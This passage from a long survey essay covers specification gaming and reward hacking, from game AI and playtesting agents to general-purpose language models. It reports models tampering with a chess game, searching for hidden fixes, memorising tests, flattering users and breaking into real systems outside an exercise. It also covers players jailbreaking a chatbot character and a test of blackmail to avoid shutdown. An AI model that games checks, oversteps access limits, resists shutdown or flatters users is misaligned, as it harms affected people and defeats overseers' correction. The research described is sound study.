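| On a fixed set of levels | 8% |
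| On levels built at random within set rules | 23% |
| Against a generator kept at the easiest setting | 17% |
| Against a generator with varying difficulty | 46% |

Training against a generator therefore wasn't enough by itself. Gisslén and colleagues credit the varying setting with making the levels more diverse. But the generator in the third row made only easy levels, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of difficulty.

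Each finished level comes with a demonstration that it can be completed, which is useful to a studio, but the demonstration applies to players only if they can make the same jumps as the solver. The solver's failures are also a narrow measure of difficulty, and the hardest levels mostly relied on longer jumps and smaller platforms. In a racing version, the generator learned to tilt roads outward on bends so that fast cars slid off, which players might find more irritating than challenging.

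### Language models as testers

A reinforcement learning tester needs a reward and many hours of training, and it may need retraining when the game changes. A language model can start from a written instruction such as "finish this quest and report anything odd". It has also learned what to expect in games, so it can detect that a quest's directions are wrong, which a curiosity-driven agent isn't rewarded for doing.

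*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared such a tester, called TITAN, with three professionals on 20 tasks in two large commercial online games. TITAN used GPT-4o, now an old model. It completed 95 percent of the tasks, and the professionals completed all of them. In the first game, TITAN found nine bugs in less total time than the professionals took to find two. In the second, TITAN found six bugs, and the paper gives the professionals' count as three in one place and one in another.

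The professionals probably scored low because they were new to both games and concentrated on finishing the tasks efficiently. In the first game, they reached only 27 percent of the situations the researchers tracked, compared with TITAN's 72 percent. They might have found more if they had tried to break the game. Of the 15 bugs TITAN found, 11 were crashes, which a program can detect without judging what the designers intended. About 30 percent of TITAN's alarms were false.

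TITAN found its more interesting bugs by leaving the usual route. One quest required six kills but sometimes finished after five. Testers who killed six enemies as instructed saw nothing wrong, but TITAN exposed the error by interrupting the fight to do something else. In another case, an item worked properly when used from the inventory but froze the game when used through an on-screen button.

Newer models make fewer false reports. Maniar and Banatt tested four models at the studio Riot Games for *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026). The role-playing game they used was unpublished, so the models couldn't have read a guide to it. They planted one defect in each of 48 quests or groups of quests and also ran a version of each without the defect.

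| Model | Planted defects found, of 48 | False reports | Other defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 8% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 | 3% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 0% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 | 11% | 10 |

The defects included quests that interfered with each other, vital items the player could destroy, misleading directions and spoilers. Several resemble the trouble Oblivion's designers had with quests whose characters died. Even the best models missed 17 of the 48 defects. Astra and Argon had 45 minutes for each trial and the other two models had 30, so the extra time may explain some of their lead. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the four models tested, also judged all the reports, including its own, using the game's code and a list of the planted defects. Maniar and Banatt didn't have human testers try the same quests, so their results don't show whether people would have found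 more.

The agent mostly reads the game's internal data and issues commands such as "talk to this character", which keeps it cheap to run. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a complete run through the main quest typically cost 69 cents when combat was made trivial. But because it issues commands this way, the agent may never press the buttons a player presses, so it could easily miss a fault like TITAN's frozen item, where one way of giving a command works and another doesn't.

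After a successful run, a language model can turn the agent's actions into a fixed script. One such script replayed the whole game in under eight minutes without calling a model again, so a studio could run it on every new version. But the script tests only one route through the game. In *A Large Language Model-Based Framework for Automated Game Quest Testing*, Mu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that completing a quest proves only that the path taken works. Their system has a language model attempt a quest many times, records how each action changes the game, and computes several short routes to the end. Extra routes matter because a quest can work for everyone who follows the instructions and still contain a mistake, as the five-kill error shows.

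### Deciding which goals are exploits

Players are supposed to score in EA's hockey game NHL 26, so a tester can't treat every goal as a fault. The studio's human testers look for shots that beat the computer-controlled goalie too reliably, and they have to start again whenever someone changes the goalie's behaviour. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to search for these shots. They limited the agents to one action every five frames and smoothed their movements, so that a person could copy the shots the agents found.

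In 20 separate runs of ordinary reinforcement learning, nine agents learned a quick shot from the left and eleven learned a backhand from the right. To find other strategies, the researchers changed the reward after each run so that a new agent earned nothing for a goal if an earlier agent had used the same type of shot from within 2 metres. One series of 30 runs took 48 hours on a single computer and produced 19 different strategies that scored at least 10 percent of the time.

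When the researchers first showed their results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in hours-long sessions. The agents were playing an outdated version that still had those exploits. This is good evidence that the method finds the kind of exploits testers look for, but Fuchs and colleagues don't report that it found any the testers had missed.

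The agents practised alone against the goalie and earned reward for scoring. Nothing rewarded them for finding that the goalie behaves foolishly when nobody is shooting, and without teammates they couldn't discover a weakness against passes. But they surprised the researchers by scoring without taking a shot. The program recorded a strategy only when an agent shot the puck, so at first it failed to exclude these goals from later runs.

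The method can't confirm a repair either. Different series of runs find somewhat different strategies, so an exploit may be absent from the runs after the repair by chance. Rerunning the old agent isn't a reliable check, because a slight change in the goalie can make it fail even if the weakness remains. A human tester has to copy the original shot and see whether it still works.

Someone who knows the game must also watch each strategy and decide whether it is a fair way to score. The studio can give the program a list of legitimate shots for later agents to ignore, but only after a person has approved them.

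## General-purpose language models in games and in game-like tasks

The language models that tested quests at Riot Games are general-purpose systems, built to attempt any task a person can describe in words. In 2025 two popular games used such models for characters that players could talk to. A designer can direct these characters by describing them in ordinary sentences, which is much quicker than setting up Oblivion's packages, but nobody can read in advance everything the characters might say.

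### Darth Vader in Fortnite

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added the Star Wars villain Darth Vader to its shooter Fortnite as a non-player character. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* reports that the character generated replies to nearby players' voice and text chat. Epic used Google's language model Gemini and worked with the AI voice company ElevenLabs, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. Epic had programmed the character not to flirt, and players could report its remarks.

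Players got Vader to swear the same day. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes clips that also contain offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people. Epic said it released a hotfix, a quick repair to a live game, within 30 minutes of the swearing. It also announced a separate fix that day for a reply to a player's prompt about carcinogens.

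The clips and Epic's statements are good evidence that the character swore, but not of how often, because people share the most shocking conversations. Epic wanted a character that would respond to players' own words, but its limits on the replies did not cover everything players tried, so this was a specification failure with a missing constraint. Players, not an optimiser inside the game, found the prompts that led to swearing, by trying many and sharing the ones that worked.

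Bethesda could fix Oblivion's characters one at a time because each had a short list of instructions. Players can phrase a request to a chatbot in countless ways, so blocking one reply may not block similar ones. Epic didn't explain in its brief announcements whether it had blocked particular words or changed the character's general instructions, so it's hard to judge how broadly each fix applied.

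### Talking a character into a reward

Where Winds Meet is a role-playing game set in tenth-century China. Everstone Studio developed it and NetEase published it, according to Outlook Respawn's *Where Winds Meet AI Exploit Lets Players Skip Quests*. About 190,000 people were playing it at once on the PC store Steam when PC Gamer published *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*.

According to the guide site AllThings.How, the designers gave each chatbot conversation a hidden "win condition", and a player who meets it can befriend the character. Befriended characters send small gifts through the game's mail, such as items that slightly raise one of the player's abilities.

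GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* reports that players soon worked out how to collect rewards without doing what the characters asked. In *Where Winds Meet players are literally confusing AI NPCs into giving rewards*, Kicevski describes two ways they did this, repeating phrases from the quest and typing an action in brackets as if they had performed it.

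As an invented example, suppose a character needs medicine for his mother. A player with no medicine in her bag types in brackets that she hands him some, so the conversation now includes a delivery. A scripted quest would have checked her bag, but the hidden condition apparently checks the conversation, which is only a proxy for an actual delivery. Brackets often mark actions in written role-play, so the model has probably learned to continue the story as though the action had happened.

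In this case, people did the specification gaming rather than a program. Some players might not think anything went wrong, since a successful lie can be entertaining in a game about talking to people. Bethesda kept the rideable unicorn in Oblivion for a similar reason.

It is unclear whether Everstone closed the loophole. GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?* points out that the chatbots do not replace major characters or affect the story, which limited the damage. A sturdier design would let the language model write the dialogue but use the game's records to decide whether the player had delivered the medicine.

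### Models told to win

A model that has a goal and can act on its surroundings can also do the exploiting itself. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to beat a chess engine. Some tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. People who ask for a win at chess normally assume it will come from legal moves, much as OpenAI assumed that a good CoastRunners score would come from racing.

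Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues object that this was a single toy setting, which can show that a behaviour occurs but not how widespread it is. Their eight settings include some ordinary office work. In one, a model has to record sales on the last day of the quarter. The valid sales fall short of its quota, but its emails also mention invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount. The model can reach the quota only by recording an invalid sale, so reaching it counts as gaming the specification.

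In another setting, the model handles customer complaints and must end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers compared how often it left out the link with rude customers and with friendly ones. In an invented example, a model that omitted the link for 40 percent of rude customers and 10 percent of friendly ones would have a gaming rate of 30 percent. Subtracting the rate for friendly customers is meant to exclude links the model left out by mistake.

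Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming among the models tested, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. This ranking is of little use now because newer models have replaced all three. The researchers also varied how much reasoning six models could do. All six gamed more when allowed a lot of reasoning than when allowed a little, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

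### Looking for the answer to a coding task

Programming tasks resemble games with a score because a company gives a model a bug to fix, runs tests on the result, and uses the number of passes to train or rank the model. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) examined how nine models tackled 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux operating system. Each model tried each task three times.

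Real projects keep a record of every change, so a carelessly made copy of an old version may still contain the later repair. Gui removed the later changes and blocked the internet, so there was no answer to find. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families searched for the existing repair. The searches often began after an honest attempt had stalled, and some spread from the project's history to the rest of the disk.

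In one run, a DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that the task looked like a benchmark and that the repair might still be in the copy. It searched in several places, found nothing and made its own plan. The only two tasks with no searches were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label to a file format. Models therefore seemed to look for the answer mainly when the work was hard.

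The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, triggered the detector on only one task. Gui considers that a false alarm because the task, repairing a build system, required inspecting installed software. Gui did not test OpenAI's models, which were incompatible with the test software. Gui selected hard tasks and counted a search if it appeared in any of three attempts, so 18 out of 20 is not the rate to expect in everyday programming.

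*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a different kind of shortcut by having coding agents build 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests for individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test required both at once. The paper defines the reward-hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

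Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Among programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points. Above 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points, meaning an agent could pass every visible test and none of the hidden ones. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

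That compiler is an example of specification gaming, but the gap also counts honest mistakes, such as two features that work separately but clash together. The bug behind Elite Dangerous's hybrid weapons was of this kind. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is at least as consistent with a lack of skill as with a habit of gaming. The measure is better evidence that visible tests overstate quality than of why they do.

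### Training on the cases that went wrong

When GT Sophy's fault rules had a gap, Sony AI changed the rules and trained the agent again. The equivalent for a language model is to train it on examples resembling the test it failed. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

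The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then used examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. A larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

Even so, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Such training is risky because the test then stops detecting a problem that remains elsewhere. A studio would have the same problem if it fixed every exploit on its testers' list and then used that list to certify the game.

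Examples unlike the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked better. With these, Kutasov and colleagues matched the best result on the original test using about one twenty-eighth as much training text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

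In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same training examples, but first had each read documents about a different set of principles. The models adopted different values. Written principles can supply the reason that examples leave open. In Black & White, the owner could not give the creature such a reason, so the creature could not be told whether a slap was about a town's tribe or the town's defences.

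These results concern harmful choices in dilemmas and may not apply to gaming a score. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to exploit training tasks that reward exploits. If memorising the tests still earns full marks, that reward works against even a good explanation of why not to do it.

### When the test is a simulation

A game studio can test the game itself, so if an agent walks through a wall in a test build, players will be able to do the same unless someone fixes the bug. Testers of a general-purpose model usually have to simulate the outside world, and the model may act differently if it treats its surroundings as fake.

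In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were playing capture the flag, a hacking exercise in which the player must retrieve a secret from a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

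In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database using credentials that one of them leaked. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

The evidence suggested instead that the system was real. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the run. The copies labelled 79 percent of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the results this way in its reasoning for about 1 percent of its actions.

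Anthropic also replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model still acted outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time, as it had without the stronger signs. When told explicitly that the target was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original plan, although in 22 percent of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

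Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain what it did. Its reasoning may have partly been a way to justify continuing. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity to check this, but the results were inconclusive.

Later, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise to compare models:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
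| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |

The two newer models took such actions only after describing the environment as a simulation in their reasoning, and this time that description was correct. The test therefore can't show whether they would do the same to a real company. The program running the test also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised all three rates.

Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its earlier tests. None of its hacking exercises had combined conflicting signs of whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Its new tests include that combination, but the company expects other gaps remain.

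### When approval becomes part of the reward

Halo's players rated tougher enemies as smarter, but Bungie's designers decided what to do with the ratings. By contrast, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used in training. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

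In a hypothetical case where a user describes a reckless plan, such a signal can change whether the model praises the plan or warns against it.

| | Praise | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | 80 | 60 |
| Main quality score | 60 | 70 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 64 | 68 |
| Total if approval counts for 50% | 70 | 65 |

Raising the weight on approval from small to large switches training from favouring the warning to favouring the praise, even though neither answer has changed. OpenAI similarly thought, in its early assessment, that several changes that had each looked beneficial separately had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It did not report an experiment isolating the thumbs-up signal, so users' approval was probably one cause among several.

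The update's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for flattery and went ahead. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. By contrast, when expert drivers complained at GT Sophy's last test before its first race, Sony AI changed the reward.

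OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that a single default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

Anthropic made a related choice when it developed Mythos 5. It trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. It released the version without this practice because employees found it much more usable and its behaviour was only slightly worse in tests. Anthropic now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake. In a later comparison on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released model averaged 4.1 and a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8.

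### Would clearer instructions be enough?

Much of this behaviour might result from instructions that omitted part of what the designers meant. An engineer asked to repair a fault could sensibly check whether someone else had already repaired it, and the instructions Gui describes do not forbid this. None of Anthropic's four hacking prompts specified which systems the model could attack. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some of their settings may be ambiguous.

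There is good evidence that explicit instructions reduce unintended behaviour. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) tested three models on programming tasks and found that telling them to construct original solutions greatly reduced shortcuts, with little effect on their ability to solve problems. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. In replays from that incident, the model went on to interact with the company's system about 69 percent of the time. A notice on the system forbidding access cut this to about 23 percent, and a direct message from the user cut it to zero.

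Permission to give up can help as well. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a set of tasks, one of which had no description, and told them to skip any task they couldn't solve. With that instruction, the models each invented an answer in fewer than 3 percent of runs, except Grok 4, which did so in 7 percent. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to quit an exercise that it had accidentally made impossible. The command to quit didn't work, and the model then broke into an outsider's machine.

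But unclear instructions can't explain why models respond differently to the same ones. Eight models searched for Gui's missing repairs, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not, though it had the same tools and instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Gaming rates rose by between 32 and 170 percent, so a rate of 10 percent would become roughly 13 to 27 percent. Some models may have lacked the skill to carry out an exploit before this training, but the wording was the same for both models in each pair.

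Explicit prohibitions also do not eliminate gaming. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, invalid sales almost disappeared, but gaming on the programming tasks fell much less. Designers can write such prohibitions only for exploits they already know about. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a coding agent that acknowledged a rule against modifying tests and then added a file to the test folder. This case is weak evidence because the agent may only have been trying to reproduce the bug.

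An instruction can also lose its effect during a long task. Anthropic inserted a reminder into replays of the Mythos 5 run, telling the model to leave alone any system not named in its task. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when three of the model's turns came in between. *Shortcutting the Fix*, which provides some of the best evidence for clear instructions, warns that such instructions can't replace a test environment that strictly limits what the model can reach.

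## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. Its optimiser column covers only learning or search inside the system that went wrong, so it leaves out players who hunt for loopholes.

| Case | Source of the fault | Optimiser | Who noticed, and when | Repair | Cost of the repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivion | Missing constraints | None | Developers, before release | Limits on individual characters and a few general ones | Duller characters | First-hand anecdotes, partly checkable in the released game |
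| Elite Dangerous | Implementation bug | None | Players, within days of release | Corrected pointer | Temporary loss of NPC upgrades | Technical account by the programmer |
| Black & White | Feedback that fitted several rules | Weak | Players, after release | Clearer lessons, promised for the sequel | Unknown | Design notes and a players' guide |
| Halo | A deliberate pause that looked like a fault | None | Newcomers, in playtests | Removal of the pause | Less time for the player to react | Developers' slides and notes |
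| Civilization | Winning as a proxy for being a good rival | Weak | Designers, over several games | Visible attitudes and restraint | Rules that experts can exploit | Designer's talks and columns |
| S.T.A.L.K.E.R. | Characters who left the player too little to do | Weak | Colleagues, before release | Simpler, weaker characters | Loss of the independent artifact hunters | Developers' recollections |
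| AlphaStar | A cap that allowed inhuman bursts | Strong | Players and viewers, after the matches | Tighter cap | Small, since it still reached the top league | Published rules and recordings |
| GT Sophy | Gaps in the rules for blame | Strong | Expert drivers, a week before its first event | Small penalty for any contact, larger ones for bad contact | Some timidity | Technical papers and articles |
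| CoastRunners | Score as a proxy for racing | Strong | Researchers, during an experiment | None reported | None reported | Short first-hand account |
| Darth Vader in Fortnite | Missing limits on replies | None in the game | Players, on the first day | Quick fixes to the live game | Unknown | Players' clips and company statements |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Probably too much weight on approval | Strong | Users, after release | Withdrawal of the update | Loss of the update's other changes | Company's own account |

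Elite Dangerous is the only case in which the program departed from what its designers had written. In the others, people had asked for the wrong thing or for too little. Somebody usually found the problem by watching the system run, and the fix often removed some behaviour the designers would have liked to keep.

The cases differ most in how long a repair lasted. Bethesda stopped the minotaur and the unicorn in Oblivion from fighting by putting them in the same faction, and the repair lasted because the game has no optimiser to search for another way to start the fight. GT Sophy found a gap in every set of blame rules that Sony AI wrote, and the hide-and-seek agents turned to flaws in the physics after the experimenters had confined them. Oblivion has the strangest stories, yet its repair lasted, so the strangeness of a failure is a poor guide to how hard it will be to repair.

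Fortnite's Darth Vader is an exception to this pattern because the players themselves searched for loopholes, as did the players who tricked characters in Where Winds Meet. A fix to such a character has to hold up against further searching, just as a fix to a learning agent's reward does.

The evidence is also biased. Most of the cases with strong optimisers come from research laboratories, which publish their methods, while several of the others depend on what game developers remember. A studio programmer who had to repair the same character repeatedly would have had little reason to record it. Repairs in ordinary games may therefore have failed more often than the table shows.

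### Watching play

GT Sophy provides the best support for playtesting. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports a failure that didn't involve racing etiquette. An agent rewarded for progress round the track, but not for overtaking, learned to follow any rival that was fast enough. It could collect large rewards that way without risking a crash, but it would never win. The team then added a reward for overtaking. The original rule has no obvious mistake, and a reader would have had to imagine a fast rival to see the problem. Expert drivers later revealed the gaps in the blame rules by racing against the agents.

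Tests find such faults only if they resemble real use, and an agent's practice must resemble it too. An agent that had raced only against copies of itself was poorly prepared for people, who may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. If every practice opponent keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a person can block it by driving on that side. Wurman's team asked a retired competitive driver to pick the situations most likely to decide a race on each track, then trained the agent on many variations of them.

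The players who tested Elite Dangerous's The Engineers update before release had the real game but didn't play it as customers later would. One wrote in the "rate of fire" thread that they had spent most of their limited time on the engineers who modify ships and on "procuring fish", and that fighting NPCs had not seemed a priority. That was a sensible way to test this update, but it was unlikely to reveal a fault in the enemies' guns.

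GPT-4o's flattering update is a more serious problem for the lesson. The people who tried it before release used it much as customers would and seemed to like it. Racing drivers can recognize a foul, but flattery pleases the people who are supposed to object to it, so more testers of the same kind would probably have given OpenAI more approval.

Testers can also notice a real problem and blame the wrong thing. In the exchange with Johnson, the creative director Alex Hutchinson said he had seen people in recent tests complain that the AI was bad on a level when the fault was a poor or missing animation. A studio that believed them would have rewritten code that worked. This is one reason Bungie's designers watched their testers play instead of only reading the surveys.

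### Narrow rules and broad penalties

A narrow rule that forbids only bad behaviour needs a definition of "bad", which an optimiser can learn to get round. A broad penalty avoids this problem but also punishes some behaviour the designers want. Sony AI met both problems with the same agent. Wurman and colleagues write that the more accurately they tried to model blame, the more aggressive the agents seemed to stewards and test drivers. A very large penalty for all contact produced the car that pulled over and waited for everyone to pass.

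The team struggled to find the right balance even after it knew about both dangers. Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends that people had called the agent too aggressive, and that it then lost its first public event because it was "not aggressive enough and timid". For the second event, the team kept the mixture of broad and selective penalties that it had introduced just before the first. It also trained versions without parts of that mixture. Those versions caused more questionable collisions, and the test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsporting.

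But a broad penalty doesn't always suppress wanted behaviour. In another of the team's experiments, agents trained without the penalty for leaving the track completed far fewer laps within its boundaries and were slower. The penalty had given the other agents quick feedback that helped them learn to drive. It suppressed little wanted behaviour because a fast lap seldom requires leaving the track, whereas some contact is hard to avoid in close racing. Designers can predict much of the harm from a broad penalty by asking how often good behaviour would trigger it.

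AlphaStar's cap on actions raises a different difficulty because it may not measure the right thing. In their *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues justify the cap by saying that StarCraft's designers built the game around human limits, so removing those limits changes the game. Korzekwa agrees with most of the complaints about AlphaStar's speed and accuracy. But in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), he argues that a fair comparison is harder than it looks and requires more than comparing raw counts of actions.

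One theory is that DeepMind raised the cap because AlphaStar, which first learned by imitating recorded games, had picked up people's habit of making useless clicks. These would have used up its allowance and hindered its learning. The higher cap would then have left room for inhuman bursts. The forum post *Did AlphaStar just click faster* objects that useless clicks can't have helped AlphaStar win, so if it was wasting clicks, its highest counts overstate its advantage. The theory is a guess from outside DeepMind, but it describes a real risk that a limit strict enough for the finished agent may stop an unfinished one from learning.

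### Goals that belong to someone else

Textbooks commonly define an intelligent agent as one that acts to maximise its chances of success. Dill contrasts this with game AI, whose success is the player's experience. The war game Company of Heroes illustrates the difference. Josh Mosqueira, who worked on it, told Johnson that people watching its squads used to find them chaotic. After the team added about 20,000 lines of speech, people admired the way soldiers covered one another, even though the squads were making the same decisions as before. A measure of those decisions alone would have missed the improvement.

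A character that really plans can also look to the player like one that doesn't. Hutchinson described a system planned for The Sims 3 in which a character could decide to own a mansion, then get a job, save money and work towards it over a long time. He argued that the player would see only a few of the results, so a script or a partly random process would look the same. The engineers disagreed, and Hutchinson accepted that the system would be worth having if the game could show the plan to the player.

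Designers can usually say whether a game is good, but they have not managed to write down what makes it good. *Depth and Design* (Koster, 2018), a game designer's talk to AI researchers, goes through the obvious candidates. "Fun" is a psychological response. Many games that people call fun are computationally complex, but plenty of complex games are dull. "Deep" has no agreed formal definition. It can't just mean having many possible positions, since some games with many positions are boring, or having many choices, since the choices may be meaningless.

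Frank Lantz and others had proposed measuring a game's depth by the number of distinct levels of strategy between a beginner's play and perfect play. Koster lists several objections, including one from the designer Dan Cook, who said that any such measure without a "psychological filter" would pick out games that interest machines and bore people. Koster's example is the card game Set, in which players look for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of several features. With 12 cards on the table there are only 220 groups of three, and a computer can check them all at once. People see likeness more easily than difference, so they play by a mixture of habits and tricks. Much of the game's difficulty comes from human eyesight, which is not part of the rules.

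Designers can have this trouble even with a colleague they can talk to again the next day. Tara Teich told Johnson that designers often ask for a feature, a programmer happily agrees to build it, and the result is something the designer never meant. The designer was thinking about the player's experience and the programmer about how to make the feature work.

The lesson is weakest for contests, where players want a capable opponent. The AI's goal in the game is then almost the same as what players want from it, and a designer can write most of that down. The part left out still caused problems with betrayal in Civilization and with speed in StarCraft II.

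### When a proxy is safe

Designers who can't write down the whole objective might hope to find a partial version, or proxy, that is always safe to maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible. It compares policies, which are complete rules for how to act in each situation, and calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

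Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner attaches some value to each room, and the robot gets a reward for each room it cleans:

| Value to the owner (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Robot's reward | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

In the second row, the robot earns 1 for cleaning only the attic and nothing for cleaning the other two rooms, but the owner would get 1 from the attic and 2 from the other rooms. In the last row, the robot earns 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, but the owner would get 2.5 from the attic and bedroom and 3 from the kitchen. When the kitchen is worth 2 to the owner, the same reward is safe. So leaving things out is sometimes harmless, but that depends on values the designer may not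 know exactly.

The safe rows depend on the robot following fixed plans. Suppose the robot in the first row could also toss a coin and clean the attic only on heads. This would earn it an average of 0.5 and be worth an average of 0.5 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen earns the robot nothing and is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy is then hackable, because the coin toss earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen but is worth less to the owner.

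Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general once all policies are allowed, including those that involve chance. There are two exceptions. One is the useless case in which the proxy or the true reward is constant. The other, which the paper's abstract leaves out, is a proxy that ranks every policy in exactly the same order as the true reward, and so hardly simplifies it. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are almost free of chance, doesn't prevent the problem.

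If the list of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result, excluding lists whose policies differ along only one dimension. But the proof starts with the true reward and adjusts it until two policies tie, so it helps designers find such a proxy only if they already know the true reward.

An ordinary limit on what an agent can do doesn't restore the guarantee. AlphaStar was restricted to 22 actions in five seconds, but it could still choose among endless mixtures of those actions, and the theorem applies to whatever choices remain. A limit can still remove the particular policies that do the damage, as the fence did when hiders were running away with the walls, but the theorem is a reason not to assume that one limit is enough.

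The theorem establishes that a bad pair of policies exists, but training may never reach it, so the theorem doesn't predict that an agent will misbehave. The definition also counts harmless pairs, such as those in which one policy would be wonderful for the owner but earns a low reward. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They admit that their definition may be too strict, and wrote in 2022 that people, with some care, had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice.

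Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, calling a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. A reasonable proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If ordinary human play is the reference in CoastRunners, and people who score well also tend to race well, then the boat that circled in the lagoon would count as hacking. A boat that finished second because it stopped to hit extra targets wouldn't, because it still raced better than most people. This definition is closer to what designers worry about, but it requires them to have an acceptable policy for comparison.

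Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before anyone relies on it. Sony AI did much the same when it picked a few agents from thousands of saved versions. People can inspect a short list of finished agents, and an agent that is no longer learning can't respond to the inspection by finding a new loophole.

### Do the lessons extend to general-purpose AI?

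These cases can't show how often goals go wrong, because memorable stories are more likely to survive. The PC Gamer article *After hearing the king of funny Elder Scrolls clips* says that nobody would remember Shameer, a minor character in Oblivion, if he didn't steal lunch so often. Most of the roughly one thousand other characters never became famous. The hybrid weapons of Elite Dangerous even entered the AI Incident Database as the work of an AI that had gone rogue.

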